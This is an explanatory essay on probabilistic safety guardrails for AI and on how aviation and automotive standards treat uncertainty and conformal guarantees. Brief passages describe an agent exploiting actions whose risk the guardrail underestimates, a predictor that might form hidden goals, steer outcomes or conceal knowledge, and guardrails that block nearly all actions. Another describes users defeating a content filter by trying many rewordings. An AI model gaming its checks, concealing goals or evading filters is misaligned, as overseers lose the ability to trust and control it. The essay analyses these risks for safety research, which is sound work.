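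Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that chose among ten options with unknown average rewards for up to 25 steps. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the system "exploded" and the run ended. There were 1,024 equally likely reward patterns under the prior, so a guarantee with δ = 5% needs an α below about 0.00005. The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was very small. When α was large, it rarely intervened and usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% true probability of harm. It still often overestimated risk overall, but mainly for less dangerous actions.

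Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. If each of 25 actions carried that risk, about 93% of runs (1 − 0.9²⁵) would end in an explosion. Correct probabilities for single actions are therefore not enough, and the limit has to apply to the whole task.

The paper lists open practical problems, including how to calculate the posterior, express harm in ordinary language and avoid excessive caution. Approximation error may be the most serious for a safety case. A neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and an agent that searches for permitted actions could find those whose risk the network underestimates.

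### A predictor without goals

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the worry that the predictor itself might mislead people. It calls a predictor disinterested if training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. Training uses a fixed dataset that separates direct observations from communication, so "the Earth is flat" is recorded as a claim someone made. The predictor estimates how likely the claim is to be true. A guardrail withholds outputs whose predicted risk is too high.

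Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

They group possible predictors by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. These numbers are invented. The paper offers arguments that R and C are small but no measurements of either. Since the inequality follows easily from the definitions, the safety claim depends almost entirely on those arguments.

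The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many queries, which few predictors would do by accident. This argument does not cover harm that a single ordinary mistake could cause. The argument for a small C is that training gives no direct signal in favour of harmful effects.

Bengio and colleagues answer several objections:

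- **A capable predictor might learn to steer the world to make its predictions come true.** They reply that later outcomes never influence the current training run, including the choice between saved versions of the model. The predictor may forecast the effects of its answers, but training does not reward it for causing them.
- **Goals might arise inside the network anyway.** They reply that such goals would still have to produce the rare coordinated pattern of errors. This reply is only as strong as the evidence that R and C are small.
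- **The network might contain knowledge that its answers do not reveal.** They require explanations in explicit statements whose probabilities the predictor also estimates, and concede that this solves the problem only partly.
- **Most training text consists of claims, so the predictor might learn what people say instead of what is true.** They make the truth of each claim a separate hidden variable that helps to explain the text. They describe the success of this step as something that experiments have to confirm.

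The theorem measures danger relative to the ideal posterior for the available data. If the data contain too little about a hazard, even the ideal predictor may underestimate it. The paper does not cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, deliberate misuse, manipulated prompts, or systems in which several such predictors interact. A safety case would therefore still need to compare predicted and observed harm, which is difficult when the harm is rare and people are trying to prevent it.

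### Frontier-model safety cases

No developer of a frontier model appears to have used a coverage guarantee as evidence in a published safety case or system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards). A likely reason is that users adapt. Suppose a filter misses 0.1% of harmful requests from a fixed population. A user who tries 3,000 independent variations would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and could then share the wording that worked. The calibration data would soon stop representing the harmful requests that users actually send.

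The harms of greatest concern are also rare and severe. Testing for a very low failure rate takes millions of cases, and each case needs a reliable judge. Judging whether an answer would help someone build a biological weapon may require scarce expertise and information that is itself dangerous.

Developers also often change their models and the instructions, tools and filters around them, and each change that affects the scores requires a new calibration. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other AI systems that act physically, similarly warns that aggregate measures can hide rare failures and that evidence may no longer apply after a material change.

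A coverage claim is easier to support for a frozen model with a narrow task, such as extracting dates from one company's invoices. The inputs change slowly, staff can check a random sample, and few people have a reason to attack the system.

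## What standards and regulators ask of uncertainty estimates

Many machine-learning components in cars and aircraft are frozen models with narrow tasks. Assessors in these industries work from published standards and guidance, few of which are law. In a standard, "shall" normally marks a requirement that developers must meet to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. Annexes labelled "informative" contain explanations and examples.

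### DIN SPEC 92005

The most specific document is DIN SPEC 92005, *Artificial Intelligence: Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (current edition March 2024). DIN is the German standards institute, but a consortium wrote and approved this specification, and its use is voluntary.

Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* defines terms, classifies sources of uncertainty, and surveys methods and their uses, such as runtime monitoring and combining sensors. For the classification, it refers readers to a 2018 paper by Kläs and Vollmer, which distinguishes three sources of uncertainty: an imperfect model, poor input data, and use outside the intended scope. A calibration set from within the scope can measure the combined effect of the first two, but not the effect of the third.

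Clause 7 contains the requirements and recommendations under twelve headings, including "Statistical confidence", "Calibration" and "Overconfidence". Others concern situation awareness, human understanding of the results, and integration into the system. The informative annexes list calibration metrics and describe two use cases, a drone landing and traffic sign recognition with an uncertainty wrapper. Kläs, who co-invented the wrapper, was the consortium's deputy chairman and admits to being "somewhat biased" in recommending the document. The annexes are only informative, though, so the example does not oblige anyone to use a wrapper.

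In *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, Kulaga suggests conformal prediction for models that developers cannot retrain. Kulaga works for IABG, the company that initiated the specification, but this is a suggestion in an introductory article, not a requirement. A conformal predictor with a documented calibration set would probably be good evidence under "Statistical confidence", especially if the developer also reported a bound for the calibration set actually used.

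However, DIN excludes from the specification's scope requirements for the uncertainty criteria that safety functions need, such as detecting people in a hazardous area. The exclusion also applies to assistance systems, so it probably covers the emergency brake. A team could therefore follow the whole specification without learning what miss rate is acceptable.

### ISO/PAS 8800

For road vehicles, that limit has to come from the vehicle's safety analysis. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, describes how to derive requirements for an AI component from such an analysis and how to argue that the component meets them. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard and is not law.

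In the final draft of August 2024, the clause on assurance arguments has sections on categories of evidence and on "the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments". The clause on safety requirements has a section on refining those requirements "to manage uncertainty". A coverage target could serve as a quantitative target, but it would also need a qualitative argument, for example that the calibration data represent future traffic.

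Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, lists many of the specification's requirements. Four of them would affect a conformal guarantee:

- Developers must trace each AI safety requirement to a requirement on the system, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure. A team therefore has to explain why it chose 95% coverage and not 99%.
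- They must report it if the component meets its requirements in only part of its input space. Adequate average coverage would not excuse a team from reporting poor coverage at night.
- They must evaluate how differences between the development environment and the target hardware could affect the safety requirements. A team that compressed the model would have to recalibrate it or show that its scores had not changed.
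- Each test case must have pass/fail criteria. For prediction sets, these should include a limit on size.

### The stop-sign example

Hawkins applies the specification to a component that detects stop signs in video. Confidence calibration does not enter the argument at any point, and there is no separate calibration set. The example starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and derives three safety requirements for the component:

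1. It must detect stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of frames in which a sign is within 80 metres.
2. Where there is no sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
3. It must locate signs to within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The first requirement applies to individual frames, but the vehicle's limit applies to signs. Suppose each sign appears in ten frames and the car needs three detections to react. If misses were independent, the car would fail to react to about one sign in 600 million. If they were concentrated on a few signs, it could fail to react to one in 16 while still meeting the 95% requirement. A conformal guarantee of 95% coverage per frame would also allow misses to be concentrated in this way. Hawkins also gives no confidence level for the 95%, so an assessor would have to ask for one.

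The second requirement, on false detections, is ambiguous. It probably means that the component must report no sign in more than 99% of sign-free frames. At 30 frames per second, that could still allow a false detection about every three seconds, which later processing would have to filter out. It could also mean that the component must never report a non-existent sign with a score above 99%. Calibration would then matter a great deal, because a developer could meet the requirement without removing any false detections, by raising the temperature until no score reached 99%.

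**Position.** The third requirement allows no exceptions, so no statistical method can demonstrate it as written. Conformal prediction could support a version with a permitted miss rate. For example, if the 916th smallest of 1,000 independent position errors were 0.9 metres, the team could claim with 95% confidence that at least 90% of detected signs are within 0.9 metres of their estimated positions.

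Hawkins combines the three requirements into one measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Average precision summarises the fraction of detections that are correct as developers lower the score threshold to find more signs. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated detector can do as well as a calibrated one. Halving every score, for example, would leave it unchanged. Meeting the limit also doesn't guarantee the first requirement, because a detector that found 90% of signs without any false detections, and never found the rest, would have an average precision of 0.90 but miss twice as many signs as permitted. Hawkins does require developers to justify that the chosen limit satisfies all three requirements, but that justification needs more than the single figure.

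The example has three datasets, none of which would make a good calibration set. The model trains on the development data, and developers use the internal test data to choose between candidate models. The verification data are independent of development, but testers add extreme conditions and synthetic images, so the data don't match the mix of conditions on the road.

A team that wanted a conformal guarantee would need a fourth dataset, sampled to match the traffic the car will drive in. The images in the example were taken on German roads with a different camera, although the car is for the UK. Hawkins accepts them because the cameras have similar performance and the same resolution, and because the developers remove signs that do not occur in the UK. These images may be good enough for training, but for calibration an assessor should ask for British recordings, or at least a test of coverage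 on some.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The closest thing to a coverage guarantee in European aviation guidance is a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to develop it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. Its Objective LM-04 calls for quantifiable generalisation bounds, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Writing from the applicant's side, as employees of aircraft and avionics companies, they expect developers to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis. The concept paper is not law, but EASA can apply its objectives to a particular project through special conditions.

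Theory alone does not help much with large networks. The simplest bound depends on the number n of independent training examples and the number |H| of models that training could have produced. With probability 1 − δ, the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most

√((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

A network with a million 8-bit weights has 2^8,000,000 possible settings. With a million training examples, the bound on how far the true error rate can exceed the training error rate is about 167 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. More refined bounds exist, but with independent test data the number of possible models no longer matters. Ten errors in 1,000 independent test cases give an upper bound of 1.7% on the true error rate at 95% confidence.

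A conformal guarantee would fit LM-04 best if the performance requirement applied to the prediction sets, as it did in the runway-detection trial. For a requirement on the network's single best answer, the developer would still need a bound on that answer's error rate.

EASA also funded a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical methods for meeting its objectives. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists the project's topics as generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness. An earlier report, EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, gives uncertainty estimates their own heading, "Uncertainty estimation and validation", in its chapter on safety assessment, which also covers out-of-distribution detection.

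The same 2026 paper suggests questions that authorities could put to applicants. None mentions uncertainty estimates, calibration or confidence levels, but several would apply to a conformal guarantee. Authorities might ask how the applicant selected and labelled the data, whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, how that evidence connects to the safety assessment, and how the operator will detect data drift. Documenting the calibration set would answer only the first question and perhaps part of the second.

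Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist or collaborate with people, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to individual fields of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems, and accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

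For now, the criticality of a function may matter more to regulators than the strength of the statistical evidence. Aviation assigns development assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only applications in which no machine-learning part has level A or B. Even a strong coverage guarantee would not remove that restriction.

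### The joint standard and the American approach

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing ED-324/ARP6983, a development standard for machine learning in aviation. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025) and later listed 30 June 2026 as the target publication date. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B.

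They also report that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence. Two that are relevant here are "expected error", a statistical measure of prediction error, and "level of confidence", a quantitative assessment of how good the model's output is. The second could mean either an uncertainty estimate for each output or the confidence level of a bound on the error rate. These need different evidence, so an applicant would have to settle the meaning with the FAA.

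A conformal guarantee seems to suit the FAA's approach fairly well, because it concerns the finished model and its measured scores. It would not provide evidence for three other characteristics on the list: the model's sensitivity to small input changes, its behaviour outside its operating conditions, and the completeness of its data.

### AMLAS

In 2021, the University of York published AMLAS, its voluntary guidance on assuring machine learning in autonomous systems. Hawkins co-wrote it, and Bezzecchi and colleagues name it among the sources for the joint aviation standard. AMLAS provides an argument pattern for each of six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment.

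Coverage measured before release would be evidence for the verification argument. Runtime monitoring belongs to the deployment argument, in which developers must show that the system stays safe despite the model's erroneous outputs and that their assumptions remain valid in operation. The BSI example follows much the same sequence but ends with verification of the component, which may be one reason it contains no uncertainty-based alarm.

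### What an assessor would still ask for

If a developer submitted a conformal predictor with 95% coverage and complete records of its calibration set, none of these documents would give a good reason to accept the submission as sufficient for a safety function. The table shows where it would help and what else an assessor would probably request.

| Document or authority | Where the guarantee would help | Further evidence |
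|---|---|---|
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Statistical confidence and calibration | How the system uses the sets, and an acceptable miss rate from another source |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | A quantitative target for the component | The derivation of the 95%, coverage in each part of the input space, and tests on the target hardware |
| EASA concept paper | A finite-sample bound, if the requirement concerns the sets | Performance and robustness on independent data |
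| FAA | Expected error and possibly level of confidence | Sensitivity, behaviour outside the operating conditions, and data completeness |
| AMLAS | The verification argument | Evidence that the system tolerates misses and monitors its assumptions |

The form of this further evidence is partly negotiable. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty Estimation for (High-Risk) AI Systems* notes that it is often unclear what counts as compliance with the standards. Fraunhofer IKS offers services in this area and so has an interest in saying this, but the ambiguities in the stop-sign requirements and in the FAA's "level of confidence" support the point.

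Developers can reduce this risk by agreeing on the evidence with the regulator early. The avionics company Collins Aerospace did so with the FAA for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, training data and test results, and the two sides then recorded an agreed method of compliance. A team planning to use conformal prediction could likewise agree on the unit of calibration, the confidence level and the largest acceptable prediction set before collecting its data.
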